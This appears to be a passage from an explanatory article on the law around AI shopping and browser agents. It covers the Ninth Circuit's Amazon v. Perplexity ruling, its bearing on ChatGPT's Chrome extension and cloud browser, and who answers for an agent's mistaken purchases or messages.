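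Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously ruled on how this law applies to AI agents. The judges limited the ruling to two anti-hacking laws and the facts before the court, and they left Amazon free to set terms for its own customers.

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin reports that Amazon is now relying on contract law, and that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the judges left open how they would rule if new facts showed that Perplexity controlled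 the agent more closely.

### What the Amazon case means for ChatGPT

The August reasoning fits the ChatGPT extension fairly well, because the extension also acts in the user's own browser on instructions from a remote model. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) likewise describes the result as applying to agents that run on a shopper's own machine.

With the cloud browser, however, OpenAI's computer connects directly to the website, so OpenAI would find it harder to argue that only the user had gained access. TechSpot reports that Muse also runs on Meta's computers. If Amazon sued Meta, the case might test this point. Until a court decides it, OpenAI has a stronger legal position with the Chrome extension than with the cloud browser, at least under the anti-hacking laws in the Ninth Circuit.

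Websites can still block agents by technical means. A browser sends each site a label called the "user-agent string", which was an important issue in the Perplexity case. Perplexity chose not to use the label to identify its agent, which made the agent harder for Amazon to block. OpenAI's cloud browser does identify itself, so a site can probably block it more easily than the extension.

Amazon argues that shopping agents should ask stores for permission first, as food-delivery apps should ask restaurants. The comparison suits a company that sells a shopping service under its own name. It is less convincing for software that clicks through a store in the customer's own browser to buy something the customer could have bought themselves. Amazon also has a commercial reason to prefer human shoppers, since it earned $68 billion from advertising last year and agents may ignore adverts.

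Websites still have good reason to want agents to identify themselves, and Perplexity's argument for user choice does not depend on hiding the agent. A shop that can tell an agent from a customer can investigate a strange order or ask for extra confirmation before taking payment.

For now, users take most of the risk. The court protected Perplexity from one kind of claim, but it did not stop Amazon from enforcing its conditions against customers. Someone who keeps sending an agent to a site that forbids agents could lose their account, including their order history and anything stored there.

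### Who answers for a mistake

If ChatGPT orders the wrong couch or sends a customer the wrong price, the shop or the customer will turn to the user first, because the order or message came from the user's account.

The user may recover little from OpenAI. OpenAI's December 2024 consumer terms, which have a separate European version, offer the service "as is" and limit the company's liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240. The terms also make users responsible for what they put into ChatGPT and require them to have any permission they need to share it. OpenAI may have revised these terms since, and consumer law can override limits on liability.

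The limit binds only people who accepted the terms. A correspondent whose private details ChatGPT sent to a stranger has made no such agreement with OpenAI, and could in principle sue both OpenAI and the user, but might not win. Smith notes that courts have decided almost no cases on who is responsible for an AI agent's actions, and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent in other kinds of lawsuit.

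**Purchases.** In almost every US state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows software to form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. A user who gave ChatGPT the task would therefore probably have to honour the order. The Act lets individuals cancel some mistaken purchases if the seller's system gave them no chance to correct the error. But it is unclear whether ChatGPT's mistake counts as the user's, and most online shops provide that chance by showing a review page before payment.

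Shoppers in the European Union and the United Kingdom can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. This would cover an ordinary couch in the wrong colour, but not a couch made to the customer's measurements or a hotel room booked for fixed dates.

**Messages.** Employers usually answer for what their staff tell customers, and using ChatGPT is unlikely to change that. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave wrong information about a bereavement fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Air Canada had put that chatbot on its own site, but a customer who gets a wrong price from an employee's email account has at least as much reason to rely on it.

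The confirmation prompt may matter in any dispute. If ChatGPT showed the price and the user clicked to approve it, the user will find it hard to blame OpenAI. If ChatGPT paid without asking, despite OpenAI's promise of a confirmation, the user has a better argument against OpenAI. OpenAI says it keeps no separate, complete record of what ChatGPT does in Chrome, so users should save the conversation and take screenshots as soon as they notice a mistake.
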